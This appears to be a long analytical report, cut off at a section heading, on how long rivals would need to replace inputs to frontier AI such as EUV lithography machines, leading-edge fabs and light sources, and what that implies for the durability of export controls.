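# How long it takes to replace each input to frontier AI, and what that says about how durable control of it is

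## What does it mean to measure control of an AI input by the time needed to replace it?

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. To train and run such a model, a developer needs chips, electricity, skilled people, algorithms, data and, often, access to a model someone else has trained. A government or company that controls one of these inputs can deny it to a rival, as the United States began to do with advanced chips for China in 2022. The rival then tries to build the input itself or find another source. The time this takes is the input's replacement time, which is one way to judge how durable control of the input is. It differs from market share and from the short-term damage that denying the input would do.

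A cut-off, or deliberate denial, takes a different form for each input. For chips, a government can forbid the export of AI processors, the high-bandwidth memory they contain, or the machines that print the most advanced circuits. It can also stop a rival from renting processors in a foreign data centre. High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that feeds data quickly to a processor's logic circuits, and manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. The factories, or fabs, that make the most advanced circuits print them with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

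Electricity is harder to deny from abroad. Large data centres need a large, uninterrupted supply in one place, and those able to refuse it are usually domestic, such as a grid operator that turns down a connection or a regulator that withholds a permit.

Researchers and engineers have tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully pass on in writing. States cut rivals off from these people by refusing visas or forbidding their own specialists to work abroad, while companies mostly pay them to stay. Developers can withhold algorithms, the methods they use to build and train models, only by keeping them secret, because nobody can embargo an idea that is already in print. Owners can withhold only some data, such as licensed archives and private records of use, because much of what models learn from is on the open web.

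A rival can use an existing model as an input by building on it or by training another model on its outputs. The model's owner can cut off the rival's access by closing its account, unless the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute report by Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), points out that nobody can retract access to such a model after its release.

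### Where the idea comes from

In the second chapter of *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that one country can gain influence over another through trade alone, because it can threaten to stop trading. He named three things that determine how effective the threat is: the other country's net gain from the trade, "the length and the painfulness of the adjustment process" that an interruption would force on it, and the strength of the vested interests that the trade has created there.

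Replacement time measures how long a country would go without an input, but not how painful the loss would be. The pain matters because a country could go ten years without some trivial product and hardly notice. Using replacement time alone to measure control of the inputs to frontier AI therefore rests on the reasonable assumption that losing them would cause considerable pain.

The political scientist David Baldwin later argued that Hirschman had only made precise what people had always meant by dependence. *Interdependence and power* (Baldwin 1980) defines dependence as the opportunity cost of ending a relationship, meaning what a party would lose compared with its best alternative. Baldwin found this usage in a seventeenth-century remark about relying on foreign countries for hemp, and he thought ordinary people understood it well. He suggested asking people who live within walking distance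 of ten drugstores whether they depend on any one of them, and then asking the same question of people with only one drugstore within fifty miles.

That example does not account for time. *Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had done so by separating two kinds of cost. Sensitivity is the cost an outside event imposes before the target changes its policies in response, and vulnerability is the cost that remains afterward. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may suffer equally when the price first rises. If one can switch to domestic wells at moderate expense and the other has no wells, the second is more vulnerable.

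Keohane and Nye left open how long the change takes, and control of an AI input depends almost entirely on that. A government may adjust its policy within weeks of a chip embargo by funding a domestic industry, but its developers may still be short of chips many years later. If the target starts from nothing on the day of the cut-off, replacement time is the number of years until only the lasting costs remain, such as a domestic product that is somewhat more expensive or somewhat worse.

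Baldwin disliked the word "sensitivity" for any kind of dependence, for a reason he took from the economist Richard Cooper. Cooper had observed that trade reacts most strongly to small price differences where a country can easily swap foreign products for its own. So a strong reaction to a cut-off may be a sign that the buyer has alternatives. For the same reason, a price jump is weak evidence about how durable control is. China placed gallium, a metal that some chips require, under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that the price outside China rose sharply. The rise was evidence of a shock, but it can't be used to determine how many years other countries would need to produce their own gallium.

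There is a further reason to count in years and not in money. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, works out how far a dearer input raises the cost of the product made from it. Let C be the cost of one unit of the product, p the price of the input and x the quantity that goes into each unit. The input's share of the cost is then

θ = p · x / C

and, for small changes, a one per cent rise in p raises C by θ per cent. Suppose that an input makes up a thousandth of the cost of a processor (an invented figure). Its price could triple and the processor would cost only 0.2 per cent more. But a manufacturer who cannot obtain the input at any price makes no processors at all. Where the cost share is this small, nearly all of the threat lies in going without, and the useful question is for how long.

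### Who, from when, and to what standard

Debates about export controls are full of claims like "It would take them ten years." Such a claim has no fixed meaning until the speaker specifies who "they" are, when the ten years begin and what counts as finished.

Replacement time depends on the rival, which may be a state, a company or a group within a country. A start-up that one chip seller turns away can go to another seller or rent processors by the hour, so its replacement time may be a few weeks. If all the sellers' governments act together against a state, that state has to build an industry. Replacement time also depends on the rival's size. Sim and colleagues cite the collapse of UKCloud, a British-owned cloud company, as a sign of how little a medium-sized country can do to replace the American firms that dominate its market. For one of the largest technology companies, building the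 same data centres is an ordinary investment programme.

Estimates of replacement time can double depending on when the clock starts, even when people agree on the facts. Akimitsu cites International Energy Agency estimates that a new mine takes a decade or more from discovery of the ore to first production, but four to five years to build at a known deposit. Both figures are right. Here, the clock starts when a serious effort begins, meaning one with money, staff and a stated target, rather than at the first research grant or speech about self-reliance. People will disagree about when an effort became serious, sometimes by several years.

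The third choice is which standard the rival must meet, and it tends to make the largest difference. The rival might aim for a first working unit, for volume production, or for parity with the frontier, the best current level of a technology, which keeps rising while the rival catches up. ASML delivered its first two demonstration EUV machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with its EUV machines in 2018 and 2019. ASML therefore took about twelve years to get from the first standard to the second, and it was under no embargo. At the end of 2023 it began to deliver a further generation with larger optics, so a rival who matched the 2018 machines today would have reached volume production but not parity. A report of a prototype and a forecast of volume production can therefore both be correct even if their dates are more than a decade apart.

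Sim and colleagues are unusual in making these choices explicit. They define "time to replace" as the time needed to restore equivalent capability at scale after losing access, assuming sufficient money and other resources. It includes physical lead times, the testing that new suppliers must pass and the difficulty of scaling up. They score it from 1, for weeks, to 5, for a timeline that is "multi-year, uncertain or technically infeasible". This scale is probably adequate for a minister sorting through dozens of dependencies, but it is too coarse for the AI inputs that are hardest to replace. Four years, fifteen years and never would all score 5, and the holder of an input most needs to know which of these applies.

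### From replacement time to the period that hurts

Replacement time is not yet the length of time for which a cut-off has any force. The rival may have begun long before, and it may have supplies to live on. A simple rule takes both into account:

leverage window = replacement time − head start − buffer

The head start is how many years of the effort the rival has already completed when the cut-off comes. The buffer is how long stocks, installed equipment and any supply that still arrives delay the effect. The leverage window is the period in which the cut-off hurts, and it is zero if the subtraction gives a negative number. The rule is a simplification made for this report, and none of the works named above contains it.

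In a hypothetical case, a rival needs 12 years to reach volume production of a machine and is 5 years in when its supply is cut off. It has 7 years of work left and a buffer of stocks and equipment that will last 2 years. Once the buffer runs out, the rival goes short for the remaining 5 years, which is the window. Whether that is long depends on the conversion time, which is the time the holder needs to turn its control into a political gain.

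With the same numbers, the length of the window depends heavily on the standard for replacement. If the rival needs only a first working machine, and a serious effort takes 7 years to produce one, the window is 7 − 5 − 2 = 0 years and the cut-off never has an effect. If the rival needs parity with the frontier, and parity takes 17 years, the window is 10 years. People who disagree about whether an embargo "works" may only be applying different standards.

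Subtraction also increases the relative error. If the estimated replacement time is 12 years, give or take 3, the rule gives a window of 2 to 8 years. The error is still 3 years in either direction, but it has grown from a quarter of the estimate to more than half. Estimates of the head start and the buffer add further error, and a rival has every reason to conceal both.

A common mistake is to subtract a rival's head start twice. A forecast that the rival needs "seven more years" already excludes the work it has done, so the only thing left to subtract is the buffer. Another mistake is to count each calendar year of past work as a full year of head start. Eight years of half-hearted research may be worth three years of serious effort, or less if the research pursued a design that doesn't work.

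The rule also treats its terms as fixed, but the holder's own actions change them. If a government threatens a cut-off for a year before imposing it, the rival can use that year to stockpile the input and hire engineers, which adds to both the buffer and the head start. The cut-off itself may also change the replacement time. It can shorten it, because money that was hard to justify spending while imports were cheap becomes easy to find, or lengthen it, if the rival needs the denied input or foreign parts covered by the same law to build the replacement. Which effect is larger will vary by input, and there seems to be no general reason to expect one or the other.

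The harm from a real cut-off grows and fades gradually, although the rule treats it as starting on the day the buffer runs out and ending on the day the replacement is ready. Installed machines fail one at a time as spare parts run out, and their owners move the good ones to the most urgent work. The first domestic units arrive long before there are enough of them, and a new factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, may take years to climb. Meanwhile, users economise. Akimitsu finds that manufacturers facing mineral shortages usually use less of a material and seldom abandon it. The quantity of rare earths per unit of product is nearly 30 per cent below its 2010 level. AI developers who are short of chips can likewise train smaller models, or train more slowly, before they have to give up. So when the rule gives a five-year window, it estimates how long the harm will last but not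 how severe it will be.

Replacement time also leaves out what the holder loses by cutting off supply. Baldwin retells Norman Angell's story of two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. A company that cuts off a large customer seldom faces so severe a loss, but it does lose the revenue, and a long replacement time is of little use to a holder that cannot afford to keep the cut-off in place.

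### Why market share is not enough

People usually look for control in a supply chain by asking who has the largest share. The standard tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a version of which Albert Hirschman introduced in 1945. It is the sum of the squares of each seller's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, while four equal firms score 2,500, since each contributes 0.25² × 10,000, or 625. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

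Akimitsu applies the index to the whole chain of AI inputs, with figures as of July 2026. In advanced packaging, for example, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market, and squaring 90 gives a score of 8,100. He leaves small, unnamed sellers out of the sum, so scores like this one are lower bounds. The figures in the last column below are calculated by simple division.

| Step in the chain | Leading share | Index | Equal sellers |
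|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production (by country) | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Models are the least concentrated step in the table, although they attract most of the public argument about monopoly. The last row warrants some caution because it is based on traffic through a single service, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models.

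These scores do help identify who could impose a cut-off. A single seller can do so alone. With nine sellers of similar size, either all nine must agree or a government must compel them, in which case the relevant unit is the country. Akimitsu scores the production of frontier models at around 500 by firm and, on a provisional count for 2026, at more than 5,500 by country, because almost all the producers are American or Chinese. A customer can try many other laboratories if one refuses it, but has almost no alternatives if both countries do.

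The index does not measure how long a cut-off would last, because it is calculated from current shares and ignores how quickly a newcomer could appear. Akimitsu argues that a high score marks a genuine bottleneck, since he has drawn each market around a single step that buyers cannot work around. That seems right for the day of the cut-off. But Baldwin's only drugstore within fifty miles would score 10,000 however long it took a competitor to open. The owner's power to refuse customers would last four months if a competitor could rent a shop, hire a pharmacist and open in that time, but if the law allowed only one pharmacy in the district, it would last until the law changed. Akimitsu concedes among his limitations that a high share need not bring power over prices if entry is easy.

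Gallium and EUV lithography are nearly a real instance of the two drugstores. Their scores differ by about two per cent, but replacing them would take different work. Gallium is a by-product that refiners can recover from the ore they already process into alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu explains that they could change this by adding a recovery circuit to existing plants, without a new mine or refinery. A rival to ASML, however, would have to design and manufacture a machine that only one company has ever brought to market.

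Replacing gallium is somewhat harder in practice. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all once produced it but stopped when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, and a private investor today risks being undercut in the same way. A government can remove this commercial risk by guaranteeing a price or promising to buy the output. So the replacement time again depends on who the rival is. A state that is willing to pay can replace the supply quickly, while a company that must make a profit may never manage it.

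Sim and colleagues score supplier concentration separately from time to replace, because concentration can be high even where replacement is fast. They give switching costs a third score. In the British cloud market, fewer than one per cent of customers change provider in a year, and many customers say the trouble and expense put them off. They could often move in months if they had to, so the low rate reflects reluctance, which would end at once if their provider cut them off.

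An input can also take a long time to replace even when no seller dominates it. Electricity has many producers, and Akimitsu gives it no index score. He instead reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid.

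## How long would a rival need to build its own EUV lithography machines?

Most of the evidence comes from China, which has never been able to buy an EUV machine and is spending heavily to build one. A Chinese machine may print its first working chips by about 2030, but China is unlikely to have machines that make advanced chips in volume before the late 2030s. Volume production would take longer because hired engineers, salvaged parts and published research can enable a rival to build a first machine, but are much less help in building dozens of reliable ones.

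### How the machine works

A lithography machine prints a chip one layer at a time. Light picks up the layer's pattern from a plate called a mask, then falls on a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a film that reacts to light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and EUV machines use 13.5, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

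In ASML's light source, a generator releases droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a second turns the disc into plasma, a hot ionised gas that emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, according to Hardwareluxx's *China präsentiert EUV-Laser-Prototyp*, and amplifiers raise the laser's power to several tens of thousands of watts. A curved collector mirror gathers part of the light and sends it to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the machine.

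Glass absorbs EUV light, and so does air, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and works in a vacuum. Each mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, whose faint reflections add up. Even so, it reflects only about 70 per cent of the light at best. After ten such reflections the share that remains is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or less than 3 per cent. The source therefore has to deliver hundreds of watts for even a few watts to reach the wafer. With a weak source, a fab exposes too few wafers an hour to pay for the machine.

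The mirrors also have to be very smooth. The German company Zeiss makes one for ASML's newest generation of machines that is a metre across, with a roughness of at most 20 picometres (trillionths of a metre). Hardwareluxx calculates that if this mirror were as large as the Earth, its highest bump would be less than a metre tall. The mask is also a mirror. A stage beneath the optics moves the wafer through the light and must align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres.

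ASML buys much of this from other companies. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) counts 5,100 suppliers, and more than 100,000 components in each EUV machine. A rival can't complete a machine until it has every essential part, so a powerful Chinese light source would be of little use if Chinese mirrors were still ten years away. The light source and the mirrors are the best-known gaps, but photoresist could be another. Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV resists, and their share of DUV resists is below 1 per cent.

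### Which of ASML's years a follower can skip

Researchers began work on EUV in the 1980s, and chipmakers were using it commercially by 2019. The table combines dates from Low and colleagues and heise online with the light-source powers in Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Engineers measured those powers under different conditions, so they show the trend only roughly. Labels such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" name successive generations of chips and no longer refer to the size of any feature on them.

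| Years | Stage | Power of the light source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Basic research | – |
| 1997–99 | An industry consortium begins commercial development; ASML joins | – |
| 2001 | ASML's first working prototype | – |
| 2006–08 | Demonstration machines for research centres | about 10 W |
| 2010–13 | First full prototype, the NXE:3100 | 11 W in 2012, 40 W in tests in 2013 |
| 2017 | First machine for volume production | 125–150 W |
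| 2018–20 | Samsung and TSMC adopt EUV; TSMC reaches 5 nm | 250 W |

Nearly all the work a follower can skip was done before 2006. ASML tried liquid xenon as its plasma fuel before settling on tin, and its early demonstration machines made the plasma with an electrical discharge rather than a laser. A follower knows how these choices turned out and, as Low and colleagues point out, can read decades of research on them. This seems to save a modest amount of time. The 1997 consortium took nine years to reach the demonstration machines of 2006. China reached a roughly comparable prototype about six years after it began a concerted effort in 2019, with help from former ASML engineers.

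A rival would find it harder to skip the years from 2006 to 2019, because ASML spent them turning a working machine into one that a fab could use profitably. The power of the light source rose about 25-fold. ASML's engineers found faults by running wafers with their customers, and they worked so closely with TSMC that its director responsible for EUV called the two companies "one team". Canon and Nikon, which already made lithography machines, struggled at this stage.

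ASML spent some of those thirteen years finding money. It almost ran out, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested to keep the work going. Its suppliers wanted a business case before they would commit to research. The Chinese state can remove much of that delay. The third phase of its national chip fund, the Big Fund, is looking to deploy $48 billion and explicitly targets lithography. But a larger budget does little to shorten the cycle of running a machine for months, seeing what breaks and trying again. The largest unknown in any estimate is probably how much a well-funded follower could shorten this stage, and there is only one success to learn from.

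### The prototype in Shenzhen

The first detailed account of China's EUV machine was Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. They described a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, finished in early 2025, that generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The Chinese team had failed to match that size, so it built a machine many times larger to get more power. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

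Former ASML engineers built the Chinese machine. In 2019 China began recruiting chip specialists working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). It particularly sought recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff, who had the knowledge and faced fewer professional constraints. One recruit was given an identity card in a false name with his bonus, and recognised former colleagues in the laboratory who were also using aliases. A team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' knowledge.

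The recruits could not bring parts with them, so the project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About a hundred recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them while a camera films each desk, and those who reassemble them successfully get a bonus.

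Parts obtained in this way can get one machine running, but they can't supply a production line. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, so China will have to make its own, and it is furthest behind in optics. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss, which take months to produce. An institute in Changchun integrated EUV light with the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Low and colleagues therefore compare the prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008 rather than with its full prototype of 2010.

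### How far behind the light sources are

Outsiders can judge the light source better than the mirrors because Chinese groups publish figures for it. The two most important are the power of the EUV light and the conversion efficiency, which is the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. Lin Nan's group has reached an efficiency of 3.42 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compared with roughly 5.5 per cent for a commercially viable source. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production sources. The Harbin source combines a laser with an electrical discharge, so the group loses some of the advantage of following a design that ASML has already proved.

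In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex drew attention with a light source it had exhibited at an industry fair in Shanghai. Former members of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory founded the company in 2024. They claim an output of more than 15 watts, an efficiency above 2 per cent, more than 100 hours of continuous operation and 90 per cent domestic components. Nobody outside the company can check much of this. Langdao did not switch the source on at the fair and has not said whether the 90 per cent refers to the number of parts, their value or something else.

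Langdao has not disclosed where it measures the 15 watts either. Tom's Hardware suspects that the figure describes the light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures at the intermediate focus, after the collector has lost some of it. The arithmetic supports this. At 2 per cent efficiency, the 1,000-watt laser would produce 20 watts at the plasma, which leaves little room for losses before the intermediate focus. Even at 5.5 per cent, it would produce only 55 watts, so Langdao needs a far more powerful laser as well as a more efficient plasma to match ASML.

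HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？* reports that staff at the fair said commercial production was three to five years away. ASML and Cymer, the light-source company it bought in 2013, took about six years to raise source power from 11 watts to between 125 and 150. At the same pace, Langdao would reach that level in about 2032, or later if its true starting point is well below 15 watts. It would then have a light source like those ASML shipped in 2017, but not the mirrors, stage or other parts of a lithography machine.

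A weak source is still useful in the meantime. EUVIC Optics, another start-up, has raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million) to develop sources that use solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon-dioxide ones. Its founder says its tabletop prototype can already be used to inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists (TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese*; *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу*, 2026). Chinese resist makers have had little EUV light to test their products with. If small sources let them start testing now, resist is less likely to delay the first complete machine.

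### Immersion DUV as a test of the next step

China's work on immersion DUV machines gives some idea of how quickly it can turn a lithography prototype into a product. These machines print smaller patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and chipmakers can use them to reach 7 nm by exposing the same chip layer several times. Like EUV machines, they need precise stages, good software, dependable suppliers and customers willing to test them, but they don't need tin plasma or EUV mirrors.

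In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making the machines. A Reuters report in The Standard identified the company as Aishengna, which the state set up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. It has taken in teams from two older efforts: the state-supported toolmaker SMEE and the Huawei-linked company Yuliangsheng. Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027.

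Aishengna's five machines equal about 4 per cent of the 131 immersion machines ASML supplied in 2025, according to Financial News (2026), and its 20 equal about 15 per cent. "Mass production" overstates this. The first machines are going to chipmakers for validation, and nobody has published how many wafers an hour they process or how accurately they align the layers. Many critical components still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the limit of five machines to delays at suppliers there. The plan for 2027 depends on domestic parts that are not yet available in quantity.

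The Chinese machines used in daily production are much less advanced. In November 2026 SMEE said that its dry machines, which work without the water layer, had helped Chinese fabs process more than 10 million wafers. The claim appeared in *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in Global Times, a state newspaper with good reason to present it favorably. Even if the claim is accurate, it is about I-line and KrF machines, two generations that came before immersion.

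Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines when they could get ASML's, because those give higher yields and process more wafers. This slows the domestic toolmakers, who need their machines to process real wafers so they can find the faults. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half of the equipment for it from domestic makers, so Aishengna should have customers even if its first machines are poor.

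Forecasts for immersion machines already differ by several years. UBS analysts expect Chinese companies to produce them in high volume in two to five years, which means 2028 to 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Low and colleagues forecast a different milestone, when chipmakers will use the machines to make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, and put it between 2032 and 2038. ASML took fourteen years to get from its first immersion machine in 2004 to 7 nm production at TSMC in 2018. Low and colleagues published a month before the news about Aishengna, but a handful of machines awaiting validation should not change their forecast much.

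China is working on immersion and EUV lithography at the same time, as ASML did, so it can make progress on EUV before it finishes with immersion. But if Aishengna still depends on Japanese parts in 2030, that would be a bad sign for China's EUV effort, because an EUV machine needs many more parts that nobody will sell to China.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Published dates for a Chinese EUV machine run from 2028 to 2044, but they refer to different achievements.

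| Source of the estimate | What it refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, December 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | by 2030 |
| Kwon Seok-joon, March 2026 | A "Chinese ASML" | within a decade |
| UBS, September 2026 | A domestic EUV machine | at least a decade away |
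| Frank Rohmund of Zeiss, September 2026 | "Developing" EUV machines | about 2041 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm or better | 2037–2044 |

The government's target, according to Reuters' sources, is only to produce working chips on a single prototype, but journalists have sometimes described it as more ambitious. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reports an ambition to begin mass production by 2028. Experts quoted in the article call that highly unlikely even by 2030, and they may well be right. Patel's term "pre-commercial" is even less precise. Low and colleagues observe that it would fit ASML's machines at any time from 2006 to 2019.

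Korean academics appear to disagree about how soon China could build an EUV machine. Kwon, of Sungkyunkwan University, is the optimist, but it is hard to tell how optimistic he is. The headline of TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) gives the date as 2030, while his reported words were "within a decade", and a company that sold only DUV machines might also count as a Chinese ASML. The experts in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled an earlier Chinese announcement of a DUV machine and said he had yet to hear of its use in mass production.

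Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" but admitted that China's progress is hard to quantify (Kyriasoglou and Engle, *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*). Neither he nor UBS seems to have defined what "developing" a machine means. Since the Shenzhen prototype was public knowledge by then, they presumably meant a machine that a fab could use. UBS also compared China's lithography with ASML's in 2004, about 15 years before ASML's EUV machines went into volume production. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, which matches Rohmund's estimate.

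In a December 2024 interview, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. People often quote this as a forecast of when China will have its own machine, but he has given no date for that, and a country can stay ten years behind for decades. In October 2026 he told investors that major Chinese competition was still unlikely and that China had "a very, very long way to go", Asianet Newsable reports.

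Low and colleagues are the only ones in the table who show their working. They use two methods, both based on ASML. The first takes the 23 years from the consortium of 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020 and adds them to the start of China's effort:

2015 + 23 = 2038, or 2021 + 23 = 2044

The earlier start is the year China launched its industrial plan *Made in China 2025*, and the later one is roughly when Huawei took a central role. The second method treats the 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines, which came 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production, so it gives 2037 to 2039. Neither method accounts for funding or for experience with i-line or immersion lithography. The paper treats these dates as a starting point, to be moved earlier for espionage, state funding and AI tools that speed up research, and later for weaker suppliers and less experienced chipmakers.

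The method has a further weakness that the paper does not discuss at length. It relies only on ASML, the company that succeeded, so it probably makes the task look easier than it is. Canon and Nikon never brought an EUV machine to market, so they have no finishing date to include. However, neither had the backing of a state willing to lose money for twenty years.

Most of the people who make these estimates have something at stake. ASML's shares fell more than 8 per cent on the day of the Aishengna news, so Fouquet has good reason to reassure investors. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also says the company expects about a fifth of its 2026 system sales to come from China. Zeiss is the only supplier of optics for ASML's EUV machines, and ASML owns part of Zeiss's semiconductor business. Rohmund also used his interview to argue against wider controls on DUV exports. It isn't clear which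 way these interests would bias him, because a 15-year lag would reassure shareholders but also suggest that export controls work. UBS and SemiAnalysis sell their analysis to clients, including investors who want to know whether ASML's monopoly is safe.

Ahn suspects that Chinese prototype announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, points to pressure on state-backed projects to show results and attract funding. Langdao has raised money three times since October 2025, and its backers include an investment firm linked to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Neither the Korean academics nor Low and colleagues have an evident commercial stake in how long a rival would need.

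The later dates seem the better guide to volume production. UBS, Rohmund, and Low and colleagues have different interests, yet all put it in the second half of the 2030s or the early 2040s. But their agreement is weaker evidence because UBS and Low and colleagues both base their estimates on ASML's history, so both would be wrong if China moved at a very different pace.

If China's serious effort began in 2019, the replacement time for a first machine that prints working chips is about 9 to 11 years, provided the project meets either its official target or its insiders' expectation. Using the dates from Low and colleagues, volume production would take about 18 to 25 years, or two years less if the effort began in 2021. Parity with ASML would take longer still, since ASML has already shipped hundreds of EUV machines and is working on light sources of about 1,000 watts. Chinese chipmakers might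 want more than 100 machines a year.

China also had no stock of EUV machines. The Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019, under American pressure, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. The many ASML immersion machines already in Chinese fabs softened the loss. SMIC uses these to make 7 nm chips by exposing the same layer more than once.

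## How long does it take to replace a supply of leading-edge AI chips?

A company that can buy every machine it needs takes about three to five years to build a leading-edge fab and bring it to volume production. A company that cannot buy EUV machines has to wait until somebody will supply them. China will probably not have its own until the late 2030s, more than ten years after the first EUV ban in 2019. People who say that a fab takes "a decade" are often mixing up these two cases, and their figure is too long for TSMC, which can buy the machines.

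Turning a fab's printed wafers into finished AI processors also requires high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a country can have plenty of wafers and still be short of processors.

### Building a fab when every tool is for sale

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. That adds up to three to five years, not counting the time needed to find a site and get permits.

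Permits for a large American fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 finding by presidential advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Regulators have a lot to review. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) estimates that a modern fab uses five million gallons of water a day, and that a leading-edge one uses as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Neighbours may also object. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* lists three subsidised American projects that reviews and protests had kept from starting construction: a packaging plant, a memory fab and a plant for high-bandwidth memory.

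The builder then puts up the shell, fits out the clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and installs the tools. VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020. The average was 682 days, or a little under two years. Japan was quickest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. China took 701 days and the Americas 736. American builders slowed from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Chinese builders sped up from 747 in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

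VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. But he measures from the start of construction, so permits needed before then can't explain why the measured time grew. The time spent getting them would add to the 918 days.

Once the tools are in place, engineers copy a recipe of many hundreds of steps from a fab that already uses it, and adjust the new tools until the chips match. Yield starts low and rises as they track down the sources of defects. If defects land at random on a wafer, the yield is approximately

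Y = e^(−A·D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose a new fab starts with 0.3 defects per square centimetre and gets down to 0.1 (both figures are invented). The yield of a phone chip of 1 square centimetre rises from 74 to 90 per cent. The yield of an AI chip of 8 square centimetres, which is close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one exposure, rises from 9 to 45 per cent. Chipmakers do better than this in practice, because they can switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest. Even so, a fab may be a good source of phone chips long before it is a good source of AI chips.

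A company that can't copy an existing manufacturing process must first develop its own. TSMC's Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process generation, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. He was talking about A14, which follows 2 nm and which TSMC plans to produce in volume in 2028. TSMC has done this many times, so a newcomer would presumably need longer.

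### What happened in Arizona and Kumamoto

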